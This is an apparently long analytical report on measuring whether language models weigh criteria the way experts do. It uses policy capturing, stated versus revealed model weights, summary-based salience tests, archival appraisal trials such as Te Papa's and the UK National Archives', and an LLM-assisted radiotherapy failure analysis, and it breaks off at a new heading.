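Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask for clarification either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Training a model to ask works better than instructing it to. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly 83.95% of the time whether it needed to ask.

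Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about details they had removed from descriptions of pictures. The untrained model recovered 14.8% of the missing details without asking anything. With one question for each missing detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% and the trained model recovered 78.2%. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a picture more closely with fewer questions.

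Deciding when to stop asking questions is harder. When the trained model chose how many questions to ask, it asked too few and recovered less. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in larger models, including GPT-5. On logic problems with two facts missing, models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it.

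A tester who uses the five versions should decide beforehand what to do if the model responds with a question instead of a ranking. Counting that as a failure would penalise sensible behaviour. It is better to prepare standard answers and score the ranking the model gives after receiving one.

Even good questions may not recover a tacit criterion. The people in the picture study could find the answer by looking at the picture, whereas an archivist may be unable to say what she is looking for. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a similar point about software, where requirements that seem obvious may go unstated until a program violates them. Asking the archivist what she means by "important" may therefore produce little, but she can answer whether she would keep the letters or the photographs if she had room for only one, even without knowing her own rule.

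## Measuring which criteria the model is using

Policy capturing uses a judge's ratings to estimate roughly how much each criterion affects them. With enough ratings, it works for a language model or for an archivist who can't state her rule. The estimates are called implicit weights, and they may differ from stated weights, which are what the judge reports when asked. A low rank correlation shows that a model and an archivist order records differently, but not why. Policy capturing can identify the reason, for example that the model gives too much credit to senior authors.

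### Policy capturing step by step

1. Choose the criteria that might matter.
2. Write item descriptions that vary those criteria independently of one another.
3. Have the expert and the model rate every description.
4. Regress each judge's ratings on the criteria.
5. Compare the two sets of coefficients.

*Using judgement analysis to identify dietitians' referral prioritisation* shows how the first two steps work with experts. The researchers looked for criteria in policy documents, case experience and earlier studies, and then five dietitians with more than ten years' experience debated and revised the list, settling on six. Six yes-or-no criteria produce 64 combinations, and six with three levels each produce 729, so the researchers used a subset that still let them separate each criterion's effect. They made every patient 65 years old and left out gender because neither age nor gender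 should affect who gets seen first.

The expert and the model must answer the same question, since people weigh the same facts differently for different purposes. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* found that Irish GPs gave more weight to pain and mobility when judging the current severity of a patient's back trouble, and more to motivation when judging the risk of future disability. An archivist might likewise weigh a record's features differently when asked "How important is this?" than when asked "How long should we keep it?"

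The regression equation is:

rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

Each x is 1 if the description has a given feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the b in front of it is that feature's weight. The constant b₀ is the predicted rating of an item with none of the features, and e is the difference between the actual rating and the predicted one. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the weighted sum accounts for. For the GPs, it averaged 0.78 for present severity and 0.71 for future disability.

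Two judges may use different parts of the scale, so their weights are easier to compare as shares of the total. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* did this for nurses, dividing the size of each criterion's correlation with a nurse's judgments by the sum of the sizes for all criteria.

### Eight invented records

Suppose an archivist and a model each rate eight invented records from 1 to 10. The descriptions cover every combination of three features:

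| Record | Senior author | Only copy | Legal effect | Archivist | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9 |

Both sets of ratings average 5.5, so neither is higher overall. The weight of a feature is the mean rating of the four records that have it minus the mean rating of the four that don't. The archivist rated the only copies 6, 7, 8 and 9, which average 7.5. Her other four ratings average 3.5, so being the only copy has a weight of 4. The subtraction isolates this feature because each group of four contains two records by senior authors and two with legal effect. A regression gives the same weight.

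| Feature | Archivist's weight | Model's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | 1 | 4 |
| Only copy | 4 | 1 |
| Legal effect | 2 | 2 |

If the archive has room for four records, the archivist keeps the four that have no other copies. The model keeps the four by senior authors, so two records that exist nowhere else are destroyed. The correlation between their rankings (ρ = 0.57) indicates a problem but doesn't show what it is.

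Real ratings are noisier. Each weight here compares four ratings with four others, so a single rating that is four points off moves every weight by one point. A tester would want to use several differently worded records for each combination and run the model several times.

### The weights models use

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used the same design on a much larger scale. They built 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers by combining attributes such as skills, experience, pay and reputation. They paired each profile with 16 project briefs and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now several versions old, score all 172,800 pairs three times. The scores ran up to 10 and stood for the probability of hiring. Compared with a well-matched candidate, the main changes were:

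| Difference from the well-matched candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the brief required | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

A weighted sum fitted the scores well, with an R² of 0.90. The model also took between 0.3 and 0.6 points off for a daily rate that differed from the client's target, even when the rate was lower. Its explanations suggested that a low rate might indicate limited experience. Some clients reason this way and others would be glad of the saving, so a client would want to know about this kind of unstated criterion before relying on the scores.

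The weights also depended on the setting. The model gave more weight to skills, experience and reputation when the contract was remote. It gave more weight to skills and socio-demographic characteristics when it ranked candidates side by side instead of scoring them one at a time. Weights from a scoring task are therefore not a reliable guide to how a model ranks records.

Hoffmann and colleagues did not measure how recruiters weigh the criteria, but they proposed a way to do it. Recruiters would evaluate the same profiles and later receive recommendations based on the preferences they had shown, which would give them a reason to answer honestly. Until someone runs that comparison, the penalties show how the model weighs the criteria but not whether a good recruiter would weigh them differently.

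Medicine offers a benchmark whose weights researchers can calculate. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, and doctors can estimate its risk with a validated statistical model from the Fetal Medicine Foundation. Cristofor, Onicescu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models*, started with one low-risk pregnancy and changed one factor at a time to create 129 synthetic cases. Eight language models estimated the risk in each case. The researchers then compared the weights of 22 predictors with those of the Foundation's model:

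| Model | Predictors with the right direction | Rank correlation of weights | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18 of 22 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT | 20 of 22 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 19 of 22 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | 16 of 22 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Copilot | 17 of 22 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 17 of 22 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Mistral | 11 of 22 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Grok | 17 of 22 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The best models identified which factors mattered most but were less accurate about how much each one mattered. Claude's weights accounted for 59% of the variation in the Foundation's, and GPT's for 44%. Among the other models, Gemini gave almost no weight to average blood pressure, the strongest predictor in the Foundation's model, and Copilot reversed the effects of two blood markers.

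Cristofor and colleagues combine five measures of agreement into a fidelity score, using weights they chose beforehand. The combined score obscures some of these differences. Mistral and Grok have the same score, but Mistral got the direction of half the predictors wrong, while Grok got most of them right and did worse than Mistral on size. The ranking of the models is also provisional, because the researchers ran each model only once on each case, with a single wording of the prompt.

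*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compares models directly with people, which the hiring experiment did not do. About 500 people took part in each of four surveys, and eleven older models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families rated the same descriptions. One survey asked Germans how close a relationship they could imagine with a person, from not wanting them in the country to accepting them as family. The respondents and most of the models gave lower ratings to people who were unemployed or spoke no German. The respondents also gave lower ratings to Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries, but some models did the reverse and rated Syrians above Poles.

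Weeber and colleagues think that explicit mentions of a marginalised group trigger polite behaviour that the models learned in training, since less direct tests still found biases against such groups. In an appraisal test, a model might therefore rate a record higher if a description names a disadvantaged community than if the model found the same record in a folder and had to work out who it concerned.

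### Stated weights and implicit weights

Asking the model how much weight it gives each criterion would be much less work. Models often settle a trade-off without saying how, which Pan and colleagues call silent value completion, but they will usually give numbers when asked. Those numbers may not describe what the model does.

Suppose a model rates a missed disease as nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should diagnose the disease whenever the probability is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harm is the same either way (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If it diagnoses only above 33%, its decisions imply that a missed disease is about twice as bad as a false alarm (0.33 × 2 ≈ 0.67 × 1).

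Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did a fuller version of this calculation for four diagnosis problems. They asked each model for the probability of disease and, separately, for a decision: diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. Then they found the costs that best explained the decisions. In all the models, the reported cost of a missed disease relative to a false alarm tended to exceed the ratio implied by the decisions. The stated costs also predicted the decisions badly:

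| Model | Decisions that fit its stated costs | Decisions that fit its estimated costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The right-hand column is less impressive than it looks because Yamin and colleagues estimated those costs from the decisions themselves. In some settings the models almost always deferred, which is easy to predict with a very low cost of deferring. The left-hand column is more informative, because a model that could describe its own trade-off would have done much better there. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general didn't reliably help.

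When given a cost ratio to follow, the models usually moved their implied costs towards it, but sometimes stopped short or went too far. GPT-5's implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. An archivist who writes her weights into the instruction should therefore measure the model's weights again afterwards.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) found a similar gap outside medicine. It paired each of 23 general questions about principles with several concrete scenarios. For example, one question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and in its scenarios the model played a character choosing between two people. The paper measured deviation as the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often its choices followed it. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal,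 the deviation averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A view about what most people want in a partner doesn't commit anyone to a view about what Peter should want, so some of that gap is not inconsistency. The results are better evidence that general statements are a poor guide to particular choices than that the models misdescribed themselves.

Freedman and Toni (2026) ran a cleaner test that uses the same choice for both measurements. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, they had smaller models choose between two options with four attributes each, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and name the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the attribute the model named had the most influence in the regression only 61.0% of the time.

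Part of the shortfall came from near ties, where either attribute would be a fair answer. When the top attribute was well ahead, the model named a different one in only 11% of cases. But the remaining disagreements were real. In 314 cases where the two methods picked different attributes, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time. The model's decision changed in 59.2% of cases when they removed the regression's choice, compared with 36.0% when they removed the attribute the model had named.

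Models can, however, report their own criteria with some accuracy. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 fictional people, each with random weights for things like ceiling height in a flat. The training examples contained only choices, never the weights. The weights the model reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the ones it was using, and training it on examples of accurate reporting raised this to 0.74. That training also raised the correlation for weights nobody had instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71. A tester can use such reports as hypotheses but still needs the regression.

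Accurate reporting is also different from good judgment. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) measures separately whether a model's choices follow the intended weights and whether its report matches the weights behind its choices. The model in the eight-record example could report that being the only copy matters most, which is what the archivist wants to hear, and still favour senior authors. The archivist would be better off with a model that favoured senior authors and reported it truthfully, since she would know what to correct.

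The same problem affects the experts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews older research on judgment, which found that people's reported weights only partly match their implicit ones. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, people chose between homes or films and then reported their weights. The average correlation between these and the weights fitted to their choices was at least 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films. Many people used just one attribute, which made their weights easier to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly. However, choosing a home is a familiar task, and an archivist weighing uniqueness against public demand may have less insight.

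A mismatch can also come from the tester's measurements. Chen and colleagues compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI answers with how they rated 29,347 of them. People who valued a quality favoured models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a text measure designed to capture it. Likewise, an archivist might say that uniqueness comes first but give little weight to whether a record is the only copy, because she also counts a photocopy with unique notes in the margin as unique. In the study, specific requests were more informative than general priorities, as people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings.

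### Finding criteria that nobody listed

Policy capturing needs a list of criteria at the start. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) studies what models treat as important without one. Trienes and colleagues had 13 models, all since superseded, summarise the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. A model has to leave out more as the limit shrinks, so what remains in the shortest summary is what it treats as most important. The researchers drew up questions that the documents typically answer, such as which treatment a clinical trial tested, and measured how much of each answer remained at each length.

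The models were very consistent, with an average correlation of 0.98 between repeated runs, and models from different companies often agreed as closely as models from the same one. But when the researchers asked the models to rate the importance of the questions directly, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with what the summaries kept. For one question, about the significant statistical results of a trial, the summaries implied an importance of 2.5 out of 5, the direct rating was 4, and three physicians all gave it 5.

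Overall, what the summaries kept had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ratings of 18 human experts. The experts' ratings had a correlation with each other of 0.60 for meeting transcripts but only 0.16 for astrophysics papers, so no model could have matched all the astrophysicists. But the summaries matched the ratings only weakly even where the experts agreed more. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the models, because the experts only rated questions and might also have departed from their ratings if they had written summaries.

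Later work supports the main finding about direct ratings. In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) found that models give inconsistent answers when asked directly which statements in a text are important, and that scores based on several summaries are more stable. Single models did worse than human annotators, but a combination of models and linguistic features came close to human quality. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) applies the shrinking-length method to the arguments models choose when they answer questions on contested topics.

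A tester could use the same method on a folder of records to find candidates for the list of criteria. If names of officials survive in the ten-word summary, seniority belongs in the next regression. But the method can miss some criteria, because a good summary keeps what best represents the folder. The Rivers Board's four-word note authorising the release of water would probably disappear early, even if the person summarising knew that the archive must keep it.

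### Where the method can mislead

In real files, criteria tend to occur together. Senior officials write most of the documents with legal effect, and if they wrote all of them and nothing else, no regression could separate the two features. The model in the example gives them weights of 4 and 2, but in that case weights of 1 and 5 would produce the same ratings. Invented descriptions can separate the features by including unusual combinations, such as a legally binding order from a junior clerk. Hoffmann and colleagues accepted unrepresentative profiles for the same reason.

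The drawback of an invented description is that it states facts, such as that a record is the only copy, which the model would have to find out for itself in a real folder. A model might therefore weigh the criteria correctly in the test and still rank real records badly. That result would suggest that the model has trouble recognising the criteria rather than weighing them.

A weighted sum also cannot represent a veto. Suppose the archivist gives 10 to any record that an open legal claim requires, whatever else is true of it:

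| Record | Archivist's rating | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 2 | 3 |
| Only copy | 6 | 5 |
| Needed for a claim | 10 | 9 |
| Both | 10 | 11 |

The regression gives "only copy" a weight of 2, but it is worth 4 points when there is no claim and nothing when there is one. R² is still 0.91, about the same as in the hiring experiment, so a good fit doesn't rule out a veto. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* makes the general point that a linear model can predict a doctor's judgments accurately without showing what the doctor was thinking. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people combined all the attributes in a weighted sum, while the rest used shortcuts.

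The tester can add a term for the combination, which here gives a perfect fit:

rating = 2 + 4 × only copy + 8 × claim − 4 × only copy × claim

Ten criteria make 45 such pairs, so the tester has to decide which ones are plausible. Changing one feature at a time, as Cristofor and colleagues did, can't reveal interactions between features. Starting from the record with neither feature, that design would find effects of 4 and 8 and predict a rating of 14 for a record with both.

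A model can therefore match an expert's average weights without matching her decisions. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) compared people in choice experiments with models standing in for them. The models reproduced people's average preferences for single attributes fairly well, but did not reliably reproduce how individuals combined those attributes.

Finally, a regression can't give a weight to a criterion that nobody included in it, which is a serious limitation when the criterion is tacit. The best clue that a criterion is missing is a large gap between the archivist's score and the one the regression predicts. If she gives a 9 to a record that the regression puts at 5, she may have been influenced by an incidental detail, such as a date or place name, which even invented records contain. The tester can then ask her about that record.

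## What happened when models appraised records

Nearly every published test of AI on archival records has given the program a list of classes to choose from. Matching records to existing classes is sentencing, although researchers usually called it appraisal. These tests can show how well a program applies criteria that somebody has already written down or demonstrated with examples, but not whether it would have come up with those criteria itself.

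### The trial at Te Papa

Te Papa has 32,000 records of its own operations to appraise. Most are on paper, the oldest date from 1865, and they range from memoranda and exhibition files to photographs and sketches. By law, the museum must match each one to a class in its own disposal authority, which the national archives approved in March 2025, or in the general authorities for government agencies. The class determines whether the museum keeps the record, destroys it or transfers it to the national archives.

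Watkins and Twist, whose account appeared in February 2026, first tried to match catalogue entries to classes without AI. Watkins wrote a program that looked for words shared by an entry and a class, but it failed because the two sources had too little vocabulary in common. The authorities are legal documents, while many staff members had written the catalogue over the years, using different terms and conventions.

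They then used OpenAI's Assistants platform, which let them upload the disposal authorities as reference files. A script sent the model one catalogue entry at a time. They instructed the model to act as a strict appraiser of public records, choose the most appropriate class, and give its confidence and reasons.

At first, the model confidently returned classes that did not exist and sometimes mixed up the definitions of real ones. Watkins and Twist had supplied the authorities as JSON, with classes nested inside broader classes, and they concluded that the model did not understand the hierarchy. Replacing the nested data with a flat table greatly improved the results.

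They identified four other things that helped. One was clear instructions. Another was limiting what the model saw, so that general information did not obscure the details of the individual record. The script also scanned each entry for keywords and put a hint based on them at the top. Finally, it checked that the model's chosen class existed, and told the model to try again if it did not.

With these changes, the model succeeded about 75% of the time. It processed 1,000 records in 3.5 hours for about NZ$12. At that rate, the whole collection would take 112 hours and cost less than NZ$400. Watkins and Twist do not report how much each change contributed, so the keyword hints may account for some of the success.

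### What counted as success

When a reader asked what "success" meant, Watkins and Twist said it meant the model had chosen a real class that a human appraiser could reasonably have chosen from the same information. Most of the failures were also defensible in theory but did not account for the museum's wider setting.

These definitions overlap. A class that is defensible on paper is one a human appraiser could reasonably have chosen, so the same answer might count as a success or a failure depending on how much the checker knew about the museum. Watkins and Twist also do not report how many answers they checked, or whether two people checked the same ones. The 75% is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

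In their example of records that look alike, the choice was between "Research", from the museum's own authority, which keeps a record at Te Papa, and the general class "Records of Agency History/Social Development", which sends it to Archives New Zealand. Neither class leads to destruction, so a test that only compared "keep" with "destroy" would miss a wrong choice between them. But if a record were wrongly sent to Archives New Zealand, Te Papa's curators might have to trace an object's origins through papers held by another institution.

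The script's validity check could not catch this kind of mistake, because both classes are real. The model's stated confidence was also unreliable, since it had been confident about classes it had invented. Someone therefore had to read the answers, which took a long time. Many catalogue descriptions were broad enough to fit several classes. Even at one minute per record, checking all 32,000 would take 533 hours, nearly five times as long as the model would need to classify them.

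Te Papa decided not to proceed. Watkins and Twist thought AI alone could not safely judge how a choice of class would affect curators, researchers and other institutions. They suggested improving the catalogue descriptions before looking again at how AI might help.

That decision was sensible for the museum, but the trial does not show that a person would have done better with the same information. The model never saw the museum's provenance notes, and an archivist from another country might have made the same mistakes if given only the same catalogue fields. Testing such an archivist would have provided a human baseline.

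### Programs that learned from past decisions

In earlier tests, researchers usually supplied the criteria through examples. They gave a program, called a classifier, records that people had already sorted, and it learned which features went with each decision. A classifier doesn't need written criteria, but it can learn only the criteria that shaped its examples.

*Assisting the appraisal of e-mail records with automatic classification* (Vellino and Alberts, 2016) studied how eight records management experts appraised emails, then tested classifiers on 846 messages from two of the experts' mailboxes. The classifiers relied mainly on the words in the subject line and body, whereas people who archive company email by hand pay more attention to who sent a message and whether anyone flagged it as important. A classifier can therefore reproduce most of an expert's decisions from different evidence.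 It would be most likely to go wrong on messages where the sender matters more than the text, such as a four-word approval from a chief executive.

Other researchers have combined examples with explicit criteria. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that used a framework of appraisal measures alongside automatic sorting by topic.

The UK's National Archives ran a much larger test on its own files. Kuppili Venkata, Young and colleagues, in *Alexa, is this a historical record?*, compared five commercial products with a tool they had built themselves. The files belonged to 20 retention categories, four of which meant permanent preservation. The researchers asked the suppliers to use only the documents' contents, because departments' backlogs often lack well-organised folders. Their own tool did best, using a simple statistical method called logistic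 regression. They also tried an even simpler method, naive Bayes:

| Method | Accuracy | Records for preservation that it found | Selected records that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 84% | 30% | 98% |
| Logistic regression | 96% | 90% | 93% |

Only 4,296 of the 18,767 test documents were marked for preservation, so selecting nothing would have been 77% accurate. Naive Bayes was 84% accurate but missed about 3,000 of the 4,296.

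The 96% is also less impressive than it looks, because records managers had assigned retention categories to folders, and every file inherited its folder's category. A lunch invitation filed with a policy's papers would have counted as a record to preserve. The classifier was therefore learning what sort of folder a document came from, which is useful for sorting a backlog but may be a poor guide to a single document's value.

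A typical backlog would also contain a smaller share of valuable records than the test set, where about 23% of documents were marked for preservation. Departments have historically selected only 2% to 5% of their paper records. If 3,000 documents in a backlog of 100,000 deserved preservation, the classifier, with the same error rates, would find 2,700 of them and wrongly select 1,940 others. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues had no figures for human performance, so they could not judge whether finding 90% of the valuable records was a good result.

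Classifiers are especially likely to miss rare criteria. One of the four permanent categories had so few examples that a classifier might never learn to recognise it, and would then mark every record in it for disposal.

Classifiers can also preserve criteria that archivists have abandoned. In 1953 a committee said that the British government should not keep records for their genealogical or biographical value. Growing interest in family history later led archivists to reconsider. A classifier trained on decisions from the 1950s would go on discarding such records. One of the products could give recent decisions more weight, but that helps only after archivists have changed their minds.

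Archives New Zealand's *Archives in the cloud* (2024) reports a smaller trial from 2022. Officials had already appraised about 1,400 files by hand, all from one ministry's preparations for the year 2000 computer bug. A system built with Microsoft's tools identified the correct class for 35% to 45% of files after training on 100 documents and 75% to 85% after training on 1,000. The fifth version of Amazon's system reached 88%.

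These figures probably overstate how well both systems perform, since the files from a single project are likely to fall into far fewer classes than a whole ministry's. Training on 1,000 documents also left only about 400 for testing.

Archives New Zealand also wanted to find records of interest to Māori, a criterion that depends much more on context. Both systems could find the names of iwi (tribes). But a word such as "tikanga" (roughly, customary practice) might appear hundreds of times, and its relevance varied between documents. Archives New Zealand concluded that judging a document's importance to Māori would take further work, in consultation with Māori.

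Some rules in the disposal authorities also caused problems. They take effect only when a person makes a decision, so a program cannot apply them as written.

### ArcGPT and its benchmark

In *ArcGPT*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe a small language model they trained on archival journals and records. They also released AMBLE, a benchmark that uses documents from an archives agency in China. Its four tests are predicting how long to keep a document, deciding whether the public may see it, deciding whether it is confidential, and correcting errors in scanned text. Paid students of archival science supplied the labels. The paper does not report how often the students agreed with one another or with working archivists, so a perfect score would show only that a model had matched the students.

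According to the paper's text, RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, did best at predicting retention periods, with a score of at least 88. But the paper's table gives RoBERTa 70.4 and puts ArcGPT first with 84.4.

The table is the better guide because its figures fit together, although one column has the wrong heading. Zhang and colleagues label it F1, a measure that combines the share of correct selections with the share of relevant documents found. The values do not match that formula, but they do match plain accuracy on 250 test documents. The other columns then imply that the retention test was a choice between two categories, with 153 documents in one and 97 in the other. The number of mistakes follows from this:

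| Model | Accuracy | Missed from the larger category | Wrongly placed in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcGPT | 84.4% | 30 of 153 | 9 of 97 |
| ChatGLM | 81.2% | 13 of 153 | 34 of 97 |
| BERT | 74.4% | 7 of 153 | 57 of 97 |
| RoBERTa | 70.4% | 12 of 153 | 62 of 97 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca | 51.6% | 26 of 153 | 95 of 97 |

Always choosing the larger category would have scored 61.2%, more than Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca scored. ArcGPT beat ChatGLM, a general-purpose model of similar size, by only eight documents, which could easily be due to chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that archival training helped.

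Zhang and colleagues' table does not show whether the larger category contains the documents to keep longer or those to discard sooner. If it contains those to keep longer, ArcGPT would discard 30 of them too soon and ChatGLM only 13, so an archive might even prefer ChatGLM. If it contains those to discard sooner, ArcGPT would wrongly discard nine documents and ChatGLM 34. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to determine which model is safer.

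AMBLE comes closest of the tests to leaving out the criteria. A sample prompt from its public access test gives the model a document and two options, "open" and "controlled", with no rules for choosing between them. But the benchmark also includes 7,002 labelled documents for training on that test, and a model trained on them could learn the students' rules from their labels.

### Records without a schedule

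No published test appears to have given a language model a set of records without a schedule, categories or labelled examples, and compared the model's choices with those of archivists.

In *Can LLMs categorize the specialized documents from web archives*, Pandi, Park and colleagues (2024) used different prompts to test models on a related task, picking out documents from archived websites for specialised collections. Adding a description of the task had a significant effect, which suggests that the models did not fully supply the missing information themselves. However, it may be much clearer from a document's text that it belongs in a collection than that it has lasting value.

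Scientists face a similar choice when they have more old data than they can rescue from obsolete formats. In *Comparing and evaluating LLMs for efficient and responsible data rescue*, Ferguson, Cape and colleagues (2026) compared three models with manual work on historical measurements of cloud and rain chemistry. The tasks included deciding what to rescue first and identifying units of measurement. They concluded that models could save a lot of effort but that people still had to check the results. This conclusion covers several tasks together, so it does not show whether the models set priorities as the scientists would.

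Some archivists doubt that appraisal itself is a good job for AI. *Recommendations on Using Artificial Intelligence in Archival Appraisal and Selection* (Bayeck, Colavizza and colleagues, 2022) reports on an online meeting of 81 participants, held to write common guidelines. The organisers dropped that plan because institutions and their records differ too much. The paper also distinguishes appraisal from selection, which means carrying out an appraisal decision, and suggests that AI may have more potential in selection.

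Government archives also have little practical reason to hide a schedule they are legally required to follow. But a model that can only match records to existing classes would never propose a new one, and without a new class the flood letters at the invented Rivers Board would have been sent for destruction. A test with no schedule would show whether a model could notice that sort of gap.

The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in November 2025, discusses ranking whole email accounts or shared folders by importance and suggests four factors: how central the work was to the organisation's mission, how much it influenced later decisions, its financial and legal risk, and the level of responsibility involved. Staff would train the AI on examples that rate high, medium and low on each factor, so they would still be supplying the criteria. The guidance describes such uses as "still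 largely at an experimental stage".

### What archives are planning

Archives are interested in AI mainly because they have too many digital records to review by hand. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues cite an informal estimate that the UK government holds 16 billion emails and 3 billion documents. But a National Archives of Australia survey, discussed in RIMPA's *NAA Check-up* (2026), found that government agencies were using AI but very few applied it to records management.

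*Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a scoping study of AI in government archives, draws on 27 interviews in the UK and the US. It recommends using AI to appraise and select records, find sensitive information and improve catalogue descriptions. It also calls for clear rules on human oversight and accountability, and for a national strategy that the UK's National Archives would be well placed to lead.

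John Sheridan of the National Archives described the likely workflow to the researchers as a series of sieves. Simple tools would filter the records first, for example by detecting file types and extracting names. Machine learning and language models would then pick out the more valuable material for experts to review.

This arrangement would save experts much time, but they could apply their tacit criteria only to the records that reached them. If each of three filters independently let through 95% of the valuable records, 14% of those records would never reach an expert. Some kinds of valuable record would probably be lost more often than others. For example, a filter that removed very short messages would discard the Rivers Board's note authorising the release of water, however much the experts knew about the flood.

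Archives can look for such losses by checking a sample of what the tools discard. *AI Insights* advises setting acceptable error rates before development begins. Its example limits are 1% for valuable items wrongly marked as worthless and 5% for worthless items that the tool misses. Staff would then check 10% of the tool's judgments or, in a very large collection, 1,000 chosen at random.

A sample of that size can easily miss rare mistakes. In 2022 the UK's Cabinet Office used an automated tool, based on word lists and weighted clues, to review more than 5 million items and delete over 1.5 million. If one in every 5,000 items in a deletion of that size were valuable, the archive would lose 300 of them, and a random check of 1,000 deletions would have an 82% chance of missing them all.

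## What happened when models rated failures and risks

Failure analysis is easier to test than archival appraisal in one respect. Experts and models both produce numbers, so a tester can check whether they differ in how high they score failures and in how they rank them. In the most detailed test so far, from radiotherapy, the averages make models appear to exaggerate risk.

### The radiotherapy study

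The Radiation Planning Assistant is a web-based program that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas developed to plan radiotherapy automatically. Staff supply a scan and a prescription. The program outlines the tumour and nearby organs (contouring), then produces a treatment plan for staff to check. Two teams had already done FMEAs of the program without using AI, and the later analysis listed 290 possible failures.

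In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find failures that those teams had missed. Each member of a team of medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers chose one of four models and asked it what could go wrong. They also had it rate each failure for severity, occurrence and detection on the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's scales for radiotherapy. The models included ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

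The models suggested 190 failures. The team dropped 44 because they were vague, implausible or irrelevant, and 67 because they were duplicates. The remaining 79 included none that the earlier teams had listed. The experts then agreed on their own ratings without looking at the models' ratings during the discussion:

| Average | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
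| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models rated the failures as much more harmful and much harder to catch than the experts did, but slightly less common.

The experts gave only three failures an RPN above 125, the cut-off from an earlier analysis of the program:

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skip a quality check | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Everyone leaves the responsibility to someone else | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
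| Nobody has the job of checking the contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

All three happen because people are unsure who is responsible for a check. Software errors made up 40 of the 79 failures, but none reached the top three. Detection ratings accounted for much of the difference in rank. Three other failures in the experts' top ten had a severity of 9, including one in which someone who is not an oncologist accepts a prescription. The experts rated these 1 or 2 for detection, so their RPNs were 90 or less. Under the car industry's Action Priority table, the same ratings would have made all three High priority.

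Nair and colleagues showed the top ten to two groups of clinical users in South Africa. Both groups raised accidentally exporting the wrong plan as a practical concern, though it was only ninth on the experts' list. They also agreed that staff might become complacent if they believed the program had already checked everything, but said their own clinics had safeguards because medical physicists are responsible for checking plans and an oncologist does a final review. A detection rating of 9 may therefore be too high for these two clinics, though it may be right for a clinic without such reviews. Without information about who checks the plans, a model can't determine which kind of clinic it is rating.

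### Do models exaggerate risk?

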